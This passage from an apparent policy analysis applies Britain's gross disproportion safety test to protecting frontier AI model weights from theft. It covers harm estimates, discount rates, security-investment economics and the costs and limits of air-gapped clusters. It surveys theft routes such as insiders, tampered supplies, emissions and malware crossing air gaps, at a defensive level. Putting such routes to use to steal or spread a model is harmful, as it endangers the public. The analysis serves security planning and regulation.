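| Probability that the thief misuses or spreads the model (invented) | 10% | 30% | 80% |
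| Extra epidemic deaths a year while no equal open model exists | 850 | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Extra cybercrime losses a year (invented shares of an assumed £200 billion) | £0.2 billion (0.1%) | £2 billion (1%) | £20 billion (10%) |
| Time until an equal open model appears | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| **Result: extra harm if the thief misuses or spreads the model** | £0.62 billion | £9.1 billion | £299 billion |
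| **Result: harm averted by the control each year** | £0.62 million | £27 million | £2.4 billion |

The low figure for deaths is the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.85 percentage points multiplied by 100,000 deaths, the smallest epidemic in the survey. The middle figure is the increase that Righetti's reviewers expected, from 2,000 to 8,000. The high figure comes from Righetti's scenario in which AI also helps attackers identify dangerous viruses, which raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 50,000 a year. All three figures already account for the small number of people who would attempt an attack, so including this in the probability in the first row would count it twice.

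The three-month figure is Raschka's overall lag, rounded. The six-month figure is close to Epoch AI's figure for hacking, and is also used for biology because biology has no measurement of its own. The two-year figure is a guess for a model that is stolen before release and keeps its lead. The developer's own losses do not appear because they belong on the cost side.

In the middle case, the sum is:

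- Deaths: 6,000 × £2.7 million = £16.2 billion a year.
- With cybercrime: £16.2 billion + £2 billion = £18.2 billion a year.
- Over six months: £9.1 billion.
- Harm averted: 0.01 × 0.3 × £9.1 billion = about £27 million a year.

The high result is almost 4,000 times the low one, although no single row differs by more than a factor of 100, because moderate disagreements multiply across the rows. Even so, the calculation can settle some decisions. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the £4 million control discussed earlier in every case, since even the low estimate sets a limit of about £6 million. With a factor of 2, it could refuse the control only in the low case.

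Cybercrime makes up at most 13% of the harm in any column, so leaving financial losses out of the law would make little difference in this example. The law's geographical scope makes a much larger difference.

### Deaths abroad and strategic loss

Whether the £4 million control is required depends on whether harm to foreigners counts, even if the evidence about thieves and viruses stays the same. If only British deaths counted, at 0.85% of the total to match Britain's share of the world's population, and financial losses did not count at all, the harm averted in the middle case would fall from £27 million to about £0.2 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developer would then have to spend at most about £2 million, so it could refuse the control.

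HSE's rule refers to the "wider community" but doesn't specify whether that includes people outside Britain. The question seldom comes up in industrial safety, because an explosion at a chemical works kills people who live nearby. A developer could argue that Parliament makes safety law for people in Britain, that other governments can protect their own citizens, and that a British company should not pay for a benefit that goes almost entirely to people abroad.

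If British law ignores deaths abroad, there may be no law that requires anyone to prevent them, because a foreign government has no power over how a London laboratory guards its servers. The fairness argument for a disproportion factor above 1 was that the people at risk had not agreed to the risk, and that applies at least as strongly to people abroad. It would also be odd for a developer to sell its model worldwide but count the harm from a theft in only one country. Parliament should say explicitly that deaths abroad count, because a court might not read that into the wording of the 1974 Act.

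It would then have to decide what value to put on a foreign death. Righetti lists alternatives to the American figure, from $1.3 million to $3 million, some of them lower because people in poor countries can afford to pay less for safety. Using the British figure for everyone avoids treating a theft as less serious when its victims are poor. The choice changes the result by a factor of two or three, much less than leaving foreigners out would.

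Strategic loss is a worse fit for the test. HSE's categories are death, injury, ill health and environmental damage, so a shift in power between states would count only through the people a war might eventually kill. A developer has no information from which to estimate those deaths, and an inspector could not check its estimate. Any number would be a guess, which the disproportion factor would then multiply by up to 10.

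But a formula that leaves out strategic loss would omit much of the reason for having the most expensive controls. An air gap, for example, is meant mainly to stop states, and a state that steals a model and keeps it secret causes little of the harm in the table. Ministers could publish an official value for strategic loss, as they do for a death, but they would be guessing too. It would be more honest for them to order a particular level of security for particular models on national security grounds, and to use the gross disproportion test only for injury and death.

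## What counts as a cost

A developer can find part of a security control's cost in its own accounts, such as spending on guards, servers and salaries. Delays to research and product releases are harder to price, and Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that they are the main reason security is expensive for AI companies. HSE's rules on sacrifice determine how much of that delay a developer could weigh against the harm averted.

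### HSE's rules applied to a developer

HSE wrote its rules for factories, oil platforms and chemical plants, but most apply to an AI developer with little adjustment. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Item | Does it count? | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, operation and maintenance | Yes | Isolated servers, guards, the time of a second approver |
| Training | Yes | Teaching researchers to work under access limits |
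| A shutdown to install the control | Yes, kept as short as possible | Idle chips while engineers rewire a cluster |
| Continuing loss of output | Yes | Researchers waiting for approvals |
| Costs to anyone else | No | Customers who wait longer for a new model |
| Deluxe features | No | A new campus where a locked hall would do |
| Savings | Subtracted | Lower losses from stolen trade secrets |
| Ability to pay | Ignored | A start-up short of cash |

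For a new installation, HSE takes good practice as the starting point and counts only the cost that further measures would add. If a data centre with good ordinary security would cost £2 billion and an air-gapped one £2.1 billion, the developer can count only the extra £100 million as the cost of the air gap. HSE also wants duty holders to consider risks location by location, because a control that is too expensive for a whole system may be reasonable in one part of it. A developer that doesn't have to air-gap all its computers might still have to air-gap the cluster holding its most dangerous model.

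HSE, like ONR, ignores ability to pay, because it must treat duty holders equally. An inspector therefore can't demand more from Google just because Google is rich. HSE also disregards whether a particular project is financially viable. Brundage thinks a measure that halved the speed of research, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be "simply untenable" for a company. Under HSE's rules, the company could count the value of the lost research as a cost, but its ability to survive the loss would be irrelevant.

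Savings reduce the cost of a control by less than a developer's fear of theft might suggest. A control on weights may also protect the code and training methods stored near them, and the losses this avoids are subtracted from its cost. If stolen secrets would cost the developer £300 million, and the control cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%, the expected saving is only £3 million a year. Even that may overstate the saving, since HSE gives examples such as lower running costs and avoided repairs, and does not require duty holders to consider market share lost after an accident. But a developer that leaves out the customers it would lose through a theft should also leave out those it would lose through a control.

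### A month's delay: deferred or lost?

HSE lets a company count lost production in full as a cost, but not production that is only deferred. If an oil platform stops for a month, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. The company can therefore count only the interest on the delayed income, plus its operating costs during the work and any extra operating costs at the end of the field's life.

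Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control delays a new model by one month. The model would earn £100 million a month in profit for 12 months, and the extra month of research staff and computing costs £20 million. HSE does not say which interest rate to use, so the calculation below uses 3.5% a year, HSE's minimum discount rate for costs.

| | If the month is deferred | If the month is lost |
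|---|---|---|
| Extra research costs | £20 million | £20 million |
| Effect on profit | £1.2 billion × 3.5% ÷ 12 = £3.5 million | £100 million |
| **Total** | **£23.5 million** | **£120 million** |

Suppose also that the control protects only this model, for the year it is on sale, and averts £27 million of harm, the middle estimate from the previous section. If the month is deferred, the cost is less than the benefit, so the developer must adopt the control. If the month is lost, the cost is 4.4 times the benefit, so the developer could refuse the control under a disproportion factor of 2 but not under a factor of 10.

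For a developer acting alone, HSE's criterion favours counting a delay as production lost rather than deferred. HSE treats production as deferred if the plant's life depends on operating time, and as lost if it depends on calendar time. An idle oil platform only defers production, because the oil stays in the field. A model sells until a better one replaces it, and competitors largely determine when that happens. According to Brundage, every leading company is within a few months of its closest competitor, so a month's delay might use up a third of a developer's lead.

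The full £100 million is probably too high, though, because the developer can keep selling its old model. If the old model still earns £60 million a month, the delay costs £40 million in profit and the ratio falls to 2.2. But customers who switch to a competitor during the delay may not come back. The developer would also have to show that better timing could not reduce the loss, since HSE expects companies to use planned downtime. Isolating a cluster between two training runs might cause a delay of a few days instead of a month.

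Some controls slow research for as long as they are in place. HSE allows for continuing losses, giving the example of a new guard that makes a machine less efficient. That machine loses the same output every year, but a laboratory whose research runs 5% slower falls further behind each year and is about three months behind after five years. The interest on a single month's delay would badly understate that cost.

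### When competitors have the same duty

The developer loses a month of sales in this example because the competitor keeps to its own release date. If the same duty also delayed the competitor by a month, the developer's model would stay on sale a month longer, and those sales would be deferred, not lost. The cost to each company would fall from £120 million to £23.5 million, although the control is the same.

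The result of the test can therefore depend on what developers expect of each other. With a factor of 2, the test can require each developer to spend at most £54 million. A developer that expects its competitors to refuse the control faces a cost of £120 million and is allowed to refuse too, while one that expects them to comply faces a cost of £23.5 million and must comply. Either expectation will turn out to be correct if all the developers share it.

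HSE's rules do not deal with this problem. A regulator could solve it by announcing that it will calculate costs as if every developer under the duty complied. This would fit HSE's reason for ignoring ability to pay, which is to treat competing companies alike.

This solution works only for competitors that the law covers. A British duty would not bind a laboratory in California or Hangzhou unless Parliament found a way to reach it, for instance through its sales in Britain. Companies that publish their weights have nothing to guard, so the duty would not slow them down. If an open model will catch up on a fixed date, a month's delay takes a month from the developer's lead, which is only about three months on Raschka's measure. Competitive disadvantage is therefore a cost mainly when the competitors are outside the duty.

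Governments could also make the controls cheaper. Brundage wants them to fund shared security tools, including confidential computing (chip features that protect data while the chip is using it), so that each company does not have to solve the same problems alone. If controls cost less, the test would require more of them.

### Public benefits that arrive late

An earlier section left open the argument that security might delay a model that would help medical research save lives. HSE's cost rules exclude this argument. A duty holder can claim only the costs it bears itself, so harm to patients who wait longer for a treatment does not count. DESNZ says the same about nuclear sites, where only the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty holder's own business are relevant to whether it has complied. ONR can consider some wider factors afterwards, when it decides what to do.

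British practice is not entirely consistent about what counts as a cost. The environmental duty to use the "best available techniques" allows wider social and economic factors. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports that regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble" in Asquith's test to judge whether a nuclear plant should continue to operate. MOD's *Journey to ALARP*, a presentation for Ministry of Defence safety staff, includes lost defence capability in the cost of a measure. But defence is the ministry's own job, so losing capability is a sacrifice for the duty holder as well as the public. If a security control prevented another company from discovering a drug with an AI developer's model, the lost drug would not be the developer's own sacrifice.

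Recommendation 8 would allow the argument, because it calls for considering whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, even partly. If the delayed model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a month's delay would mean about 83 more deaths, or £225 million at £2.7 million each. These deaths are a loss even if the developer's profits are only deferred, because a later treatment can't help people who have already died. Adding the £225 million to the developer's own £23.5 million gives a cost 9.2 times the £27 million of harm averted. The developer would then have a serious argument that the control was disproportionate.

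But the developer would supply the figure of 1,000 deaths, and an inspector could do little to check it. A delay would also postpone any harm that the model does in ordinary use, which the developer would have less incentive to estimate. The Taskforce quotes HSE's view that wider benefits of this kind are a matter for government, not HSE. If Parliament wanted them to count, ministers should decide how much weight to give them across the industry, rather than leave each developer to argue that its research is too valuable to slow down.

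### Discounting

Costs and benefits often fall in different years, so analysts convert them to present values:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

HSE sets a minimum discount rate of 3.5% a year for future costs and savings and a maximum of 1.5% for future health and safety benefits, labelling both as 2003 figures. At these rates, £1 million in ten years' time counts as £709,000 today if it is a cost and £862,000 if it is a safety benefit.

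HSE discounts benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, rather than the 3.5% it uses for costs, because it assumes that the value people place on safety grows by about 2% a year as their incomes rise. An analyst who uses 1.5% should therefore not also increase the future value of preventing a death in line with incomes, because that would count the growth twice.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for government economists published in February, keeps both rates. It builds the 3.5% from three parts:

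- 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner
- 1% for the risk of unpredictable disruption, such as a natural disaster
- 2% because people expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them.

HM Treasury leaves out the third part for effects on health and life, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. Both rates apply to inflation-adjusted amounts.

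Discounting costs and benefits at different rates can change a close decision. Suppose a control costs £11 million a year and averts £1 million of harm a year for ten years. Without discounting, the cost is 11 times the benefit, so a developer with a disproportion factor of 10 could refuse the control. With discounting, the cost is £91.5 million and the benefit £9.2 million, a ratio of 9.9, so the developer must adopt it. HSE requires duty holders to check for this whenever a measure has significant future costs. Discounting raises the ratio for a secure building that the developer pays for at the start, because only the benefits shrink. For a control that protects one model for two years, discounting changes the ratio by about 3% at most, far less than the uncertainty about the harm.

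The discount rates may be changing. In June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that HM Treasury commissioned, recommended a single rate of 3% for the first 30 years and no separate rate for health. Analysts would instead increase the money value of health over time. If that value kept growing by 2% a year, the effective rate for safety benefits would fall to about 1%.

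Freeman and Groom also recommended a 1.5% discount rate for public projects that insure society against severe shocks, and their examples include counter-terrorism measures meant to prevent the largest attacks. Protecting the most dangerous weights has a similar purpose, although the exception is for public projects and would need HM Treasury's agreement. In *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), HM Treasury promised a formal response to the recommendations, and it has since published one alongside its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). A developer should check that response before relying on the 2003 figures.

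## How the test differs from economic models of security spending

Economists who study computer security usually look for the amount of spending that leaves an organisation best off overall. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). It has no disproportion factor, so adding one gives an idea of how much the word "gross" would raise a developer's required spending.

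### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model uses four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the organisation spends nothing more on security.
- L, the potential loss, is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

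Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year of a serious attempt to steal a developer's weights, and that a theft would cost $10 billion. L is then $1 billion. If half of such attempts would succeed, v is 0.5 and the expected loss, vL, is $500 million a year.

Gordon and Loeb assume that S falls as spending rises, but by less with each extra dollar, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The organisation wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss that remains:

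total cost = z + L × S(z, v).

Total cost is lowest when the last dollar spent on security reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. Below that level of spending, another dollar would reduce expected loss by more than a dollar, and above it, by less than a dollar.

One of the simplest functions that fits these assumptions is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. An extra dollar then reduces the expected loss by avL/(az + 1)². Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives

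z = (√(vLa) − 1)/a.

If a is 1 per $100 million, the first $100 million of spending halves the chance of a successful attack. Then vLa is 5, its square root is about 2.24, and the best amount to spend is about $124 million. Spending that amount lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 22% and the total cost from $500 million to $347 million.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

In this example the developer spends about a quarter of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of function, including this one, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They left open whether this limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions.

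Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that it does hold whenever S is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by a constant or shrinking percentage. Independent controls produce this pattern if the organisation buys the best value first. For example, if each of three equally priced controls stops half of the attacks that reach it, the chance of a successful attack falls from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, then about 6%.

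The proof is short. Let p be the probability of success that remains at the best spending z. At that point the logarithm of the expected loss has a slope of −1/(Lp), and a log-convex curve never drops below its tangent. Following the tangent back to zero spending gives

ln(vL) ≥ ln(Lp) + z/(Lp).

Writing r for z/(Lp), this rearranges to z ≤ vL × r × e^(−r), and r × e^(−r) is never more than 1/e.

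The limit fails for some other functions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped several of the model's assumptions. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hausken tried S-shaped and straight-line functions, among others. Willemson kept Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and still found functions for which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on how smoothly the function S curves, he could bring that share as close to 100% as he liked.

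His functions describe threats that a large enough sum almost removes. It makes sense to pay $499 million to eliminate an expected loss of $500 million, although the price is 99.8% of the loss. (Krutilla and colleagues cite work by Baryshnikov in 2012 as showing that log-convexity is necessary for the 37% rule. Lelarge's proof makes it sufficient, which is weaker. A function could break the pattern at some enormous level of spending without affecting the best level.)

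Model weights can easily break the pattern. Suppose that a thief could come in through the network or bribe an employee, that closing each route costs $100 million, and that the thief will use whichever is open. Closing only one route then achieves nothing. If the expected loss is $250 million, the developer should spend $200 million, or 80% of that loss, to close both.

Some writers nevertheless treat 37% as a general ceiling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents and says any programme that spends more is "over-insuring". *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), however, notes that the rule does not follow from the model's general assumptions.

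Gordon and Loeb also said that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, where people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. The attacker in their model never reacts to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also finds that a strategic attacker raises the best level of spending, because the attacker's own investment weakens the defences. A developer that cited the 37% rule to refuse a control on dangerous weights would be applying it well outside the conditions the model assumes.

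### Adding a disproportion factor

To put HSE's test into the model, count each dollar of expected harm as D dollars, where D is the disproportion factor. The best spending becomes

z = (√(DvLa) − 1)/a,

and the last dollar averts only 1/D dollars of harm. The table keeps the same numbers and treats all of L as harm to other people, because HSE applies the factor only to that.

| Disproportion factor | Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected harm that remains |
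|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $124 million | 22% | $224 million |
| 2 | $216 million | 16% | $158 million |
| 3 | $287 million | 13% | $129 million |
| 10 | $607 million | 7% | $71 million |

With a factor of 10, the developer spends $607 million, which is more than the $500 million of harm it would expect if it did nothing, and society still expects $71 million of harm. This would be absurd in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the test requires the next control unless it costs more than ten times the harm it averts, and no control exceeds that limit until spending reaches $607 million. Multiplied by ten, the original expected harm is $5 billion, and $607 million is only 12% of that.

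For functions that obey the 37% rule, the ceiling on spending becomes D/e times the expected loss, which is more than the expected loss once D is above about 2.7. In these cases, a developer would therefore never have to spend more than the expected loss under HSE's factor of 2 for low risks to the public, but could have to under its factor of 10 for high risks.

Spending rises more slowly than the factor because each increase in spending buys less protection than the last. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 multiplies spending by about five and cuts the remaining probability by about two thirds.

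The factor can matter more for weights that are very hard to protect. In Gordon and Loeb's second class of functions, S = v^(az + 1), protecting extremely vulnerable information is so expensive that the best choice may be to spend nothing. In their example, spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 10% and 70%. A factor of 10 would widen that range to about 0.5% to 97%. A developer convinced that a foreign agency would probably steal the weights anyway could often justify spending nothing under the economic model, but rarely under the test.

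### One control at a time, or the whole programme?

The figures in the table apply if an inspector judges each extra dollar separately. An inspector who judged the programme as a whole would find that $607 million averts $429 million of harm, a ratio of cost to harm averted of only 1.4. That ratio would not reach 10 until spending rose to $4.9 billion, where attacks succeed 1% of the time and the last dollar averts a fifth of a cent of harm.

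HSE's rules do not clearly exclude the larger figure. HSE tells inspectors to compare every combination of options with the same baseline, and it expects duty holders to choose the safest option that passes. Read literally, these instructions lead to $4.9 billion. But the benefits of a cheap, effective control would then justify spending on a nearly useless one in the same package, and it is hard to see why needing the first should make the second compulsory.

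Judging every control separately leads to the opposite error when thieves have a choice of routes. In the example with two routes, neither control averts any harm by itself, so a developer could refuse both. The sensible rule is to judge controls together if they work only together, and otherwise by what each one adds. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision, which gives inspectors discretion to apply such a rule.

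Gordon and Loeb's model also covers only a single period, so it treats a secure building as if it wore out within the year. Krutilla and colleagues let security assets last, and count wear and the return the organisation could have earned on the money as annual costs. If those two costs come to 25% of the asset's value a year, the best stock of security in the example rises from $124 million to $347 million. A disproportion factor of 4 in the one-year model would give the same figure. A developer that builds durable defences may therefore appear biased towards safety when it is only minimising its costs.

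### Harm to others is a separate reason to spend more

Gordon and Loeb's L is the loss to the firm, so it leaves out externalities, which are harms that the firm's decisions do to other people. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities can lead to "rational underinvestment" in security by private companies. An essay published by the think tank IFP makes the same point about AI companies. A foreign state could plant a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war without hurting the company's profits in peacetime.

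Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added externalities to the model in 2015. Krutilla and colleagues report that once the harm to others is more than 172% of the firm's own expected loss, the ceiling on the best spending for society exceeds the firm's loss. The figure follows from the 37% rule. If the firm loses 1 and others lose 1.72, the total is 2.72, and 1/e (about 37%) of that is about 1.

Suppose that the developer bears 5% of the harm from a theft, as in the first section's example, so that L is $1 billion for the developer and $20 billion for everyone including the developer. The other numbers stay the same.

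| What the developer weighs | Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | $124 million | 22% |
| Everyone's losses, equally | $900 million | 5% |
| Its own losses, plus ten times everyone else's | $2.99 billion | 1.6% |

The third row leaves the developer's own losses unmultiplied, in line with HSE's rules.

Counting harm to others raises spending by a factor of about seven and removes most of the risk. The bias towards safety then roughly triples that spending and lowers an attack's chance of success from 5% to 1.6%. Someone who thinks the test shouldn't require "gross" disproportion could still want Parliament to make AI developers duty holders, with a disproportion factor of 1, because most of the improvement in security comes from making developers count harm to others.

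Externalities do not always lead to underspending. Krutilla and colleagues describe a model by Farrow and Szanton in which protecting one site diverts attacks to others. If a developer's new defences merely send the thief to a competitor with an equally dangerous model, they protect the developer without making the public safer. Rules that apply to every developer reduce this problem because they leave the thief fewer easy targets.

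### The Hand rule

American negligence law has a well-known formula for counting harm to others without any bias towards safety. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, two years before Edwards, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Hand said that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

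B < PL.

When a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P has to be the size of the reduction. The right-hand side is then the harm averted, and the gross disproportion test differs only in multiplying that harm by D. Under Hand's formula, a developer could therefore refuse the £4 million control that averts £1 million of harm. Hand's formula leads to the $900 million in the second row of the last table.

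According to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a claimant named Maria Calles argued in the 2000s that the manufacturer Scripto should have made its cigarette lighters childproof. This would have cost $50 million and avoided $200–270 million of damage from fires. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find negligence on those facts, and the parties settled. Under Hand's formula, childproofing would have been required only if it cost less than $200–270 million, whereas a British regulator using a factor of 10 could have demanded it at up to ten times that cost.

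The same article notes that McDonald's and Ford had no such success with the formula, so a company can't rely on a jury to accept its arithmetic. It also explains that the standard version of the formula adds up the burdens on everyone affected. A longer wait for patients who need a new treatment could therefore count against a security control under Hand's formula, but not under HSE's rules.

Negligence law is also weak for model weights because it makes a company pay after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion faces the same maximum loss whether a theft does $50 billion of harm or $5 trillion, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond $50 billion. A duty that a regulator can enforce before any theft does not depend on the developer's ability to pay compensation.

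### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

Economists object that a factor above 1 wastes money that could save more lives if spent on something else. A contributor to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a thread on a forum for British safety professionals, gives an example. If preventing a death is worth just over £2 million, a factor of 10 could mean spending £20 million to prevent one, and that money would do much more for people's health elsewhere.

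In the first disproportion table, raising the factor from 1 to 10 costs an extra $483 million and averts a further $153 million of harm. If all of that harm is deaths, valued at $3.5 million (about £2.7 million) each, the extra security prevents about 44 deaths. The same money spent on measures that only just pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would prevent about 138.

Defenders of the factor can reply that the money would not be spent that way. A developer that avoids spending $483 million on security will not give the savings to a hospital, and will probably buy more chips. The objection is strongest when one body controls both budgets, as when a health service chooses between two treatments. When a private company spends less on security, its shareholders keep the savings while other people bear the extra risk.

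That reply fails within a single company, though. Suppose a developer applies a factor of 10 to the theft of its weights and a factor of 2 to some less serious risk to the public. The last $1 million it spends on preventing theft averts $100,000 of harm, and the last $1 million it spends on the other risk averts $500,000. Moving $1 million from the first risk to the second would avert $400,000 more harm at no extra cost, but the developer would then fail the test. The only defence of the test is that the developer owes a duty to each group of people at risk and may not trade one group's safety for another's. That is a respectable moral position, but it means accepting more harm in total.

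It is much weaker when the same people benefit either way. If the worst consequence of a theft is an epidemic, a developer might prevent more deaths by paying for DNA companies to screen their orders than by adding another layer of security around the weights. HSE already expects duty holders to consider limiting the consequences of an accident as well as preventing it. A regulator of model weights could accept the screening in place of the extra layer if the developer could show that the screening averted at least as much harm.

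## Air-gapped clusters: what they prevent and what they cost

An air-gapped cluster has no cable or radio link to anything outside it, so data gets in or out only when somebody carries it, for instance on a disk. People also use the term loosely for setups that keep some connection.

| Arrangement | Data coming in | Data going out |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Whatever the rules permit | Whatever the rules permit |
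| One-way link | Only if the link points inwards | Only if the link points outwards |
| Limit on outbound bandwidth | Unrestricted | Permitted, but slowly |
| Air gap | Only what people carry | Only what people carry |

A firewall inspects traffic and blocks what its rules forbid. An intruder who finds a flaw in it, or makes stolen data look like permitted traffic, can communicate through it. A one-way link is hardware that can pass data in only one direction. RAND (2024) recommends one at SL4 for sending security logs to a separate network, where an intruder cannot edit them. A link that passes data only inward would keep weights from leaving by that route but would still let in malicious software. A bandwidth limit allows traffic both ways but caps how fast data can leave.

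### How the SL5 Standard isolates weights

Thiergart and colleagues combine an air gap with a bandwidth limit. Inside the air-gapped development network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights of the most dangerous models and the systems that have to read those weights. These include systems for training and running the models, and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

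A link connects each enclave to the rest of the isolated network so that staff can send in approved code and questions and receive answers. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and this limit should hold even if nobody notices a theft. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped", but strictly speaking, only the outer boundary is an air gap.

A cap on outgoing bandwidth works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. To save bandwidth, an enclave could send only a model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning. It could also send a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.

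The isolated network can span several sites, including offices in other cities. Each link between sites is encrypted by at least two devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Over these distances the isolation depends on encryption, because the cables run through places the developer does not control. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a capable state.

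The rules for enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A developer has to ship encrypted disks to send more data than the cap permits, such as a copy of a new model for another site.

An air gap is awkward for training spread over several sites, where groups of chips repeatedly exchange their adjustments to the weights. Disks can carry enough data, since a courier who delivers one terabyte a day matches a link of nearly 12 megabytes per second. But chips in an ordinary training run exchange adjustments far more often than a courier could travel. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may prove infeasible, and they suggest one speculative alternative, in which the sites synchronise once a day by disk. If that doesn't work, the developer has to fit each training run into one very large secure building.

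The developer must also bring in training data and software from outside. Under the draft, all external data first enters a physically separate staging area, where automated tools scan for malicious content and people review whatever the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An attack hidden in the training data could therefore still reach the cluster.

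### What an air gap stops

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints RAND's list of attack vectors, and an air gap works best against the remote ones. Someone who exploits unpatched software over the internet, guesses a password or finds a badly configured server must be able to connect to the machine. Isolation also prevents outsiders from reconstructing a model from its answers, because they cannot query it. Even weak attackers can try several of these methods, so an air gap removes many of the easiest ways to steal weights.

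It does much less about the other vectors:

- **Insiders.** An employee who takes a bribe, gives in to extortion or joined the company as a spy already works inside the gap.
- **Suppliers.** If a manufacturer or an intelligence agency has tampered with a piece of equipment, the developer's own staff will carry it in.
- **Physical access.** A burglar or a soldier who reaches the machines does not need a network.
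- **Emissions.** Computers give off radio signals, sound and heat, from which a nearby listener can sometimes recover information.
- **Stray copies.** The gap does not protect a forgotten backup on an ordinary server.

An air gap still makes some of these thefts harder. A dishonest employee has to carry the file past the guards instead of uploading it. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought it infeasible to steal a whole set of weights through emissions, because so little data leaks that way. A small secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights, is easier to steal this way.

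Determined attackers have broken into isolated networks many times. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that reached such networks over 15 years. ESET suspected state involvement in all 17, and many had run for years before anyone detected them. This suggests that an air gap keeps out ordinary criminals, but the evidence is limited because isolated networks mostly hold secrets that states want, and the count excludes undetected malware.

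Air gaps also fail by accident. Many classified networks have automatic tests for unintended connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such connections turn up about 300 times a year. Staff are most tempted to make a connection on purpose when something important has broken. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore forbids them to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, and a developer that follows this rule will have longer outages.

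### Which models could sit behind one

A company that sells access to a model over the internet has to connect the model to the internet, so RAND exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation at SL5. For those models it proposes tamper-proof devices that would run the model but could not release its weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024.

Air-gapping is better suited to training, internal use and unreleased models. It is also better suited to a model that does AI research for its own developer, which is the draft standard's main use case. An air-gapped cluster could also serve a few customers. Nevo suggests that small secure facilities could handle sensitive work for government clients.

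An air gap loses much of its benefit once the model goes on sale, because a thief can then steal the copy on the connected servers. But delaying the theft still shortens the thief's lead over open models. In an earlier example, a thief who took a model on the first day of internal use gained a nine-month lead. If an air gap forced the thief to wait six months for the commercial release, the lead would shrink to three months. The air gap is therefore more valuable the longer the developer keeps the model to itself, and adds little if the model goes on sale within weeks.

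### What an air-gapped cluster would cost

Nevo gives the largest figure in an essay published by IFP, writing that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" in funding. The US government would own the facilities and run them jointly with private companies. Nevo does not break the figure down or say how many facilities it would buy, so it is best treated as a guess about scale.

It is also a poor guide to the cost of the air gap, because HSE's rules count only the extra cost of isolation, and ordinary data centres are already expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year in total. That covers servers, the building, power connections, land, electricity, maintenance, staff, water and taxes, with purchase costs spread over the life of each asset.

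Most of that money goes on computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. That difference implies equipment worth roughly $30 billion. Electricity would cost about $0.6 billion a year under Epoch AI's assumptions about use and prices. Equipping a single ordinary site of this size therefore costs tens of billions of dollars, so Nevo's figure could consist mostly of chips that the developer would have bought anyway.

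Epoch AI adds 7–10% to construction costs for liquid cooling but nothing for unusual security. Thiergart and colleagues describe what a secure building would need but don't price it. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier against eavesdropping, with shielding against radio signals and, wherever safety codes permit, no windows. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors. These features add to the cost of the building, which is much smaller than the cost of the chips. Not all of them are specific to an air gap, since a developer might want interlocking doors even if its network weren't isolated.

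Lost productivity could easily cost more than the building work, because it also wastes capacity on expensive equipment. If isolation reduced the useful output of Epoch AI's model site by 1%, it would waste about $85 million (£65 million) a year, before counting researchers' time. A 5% loss would waste about $425 million a year.

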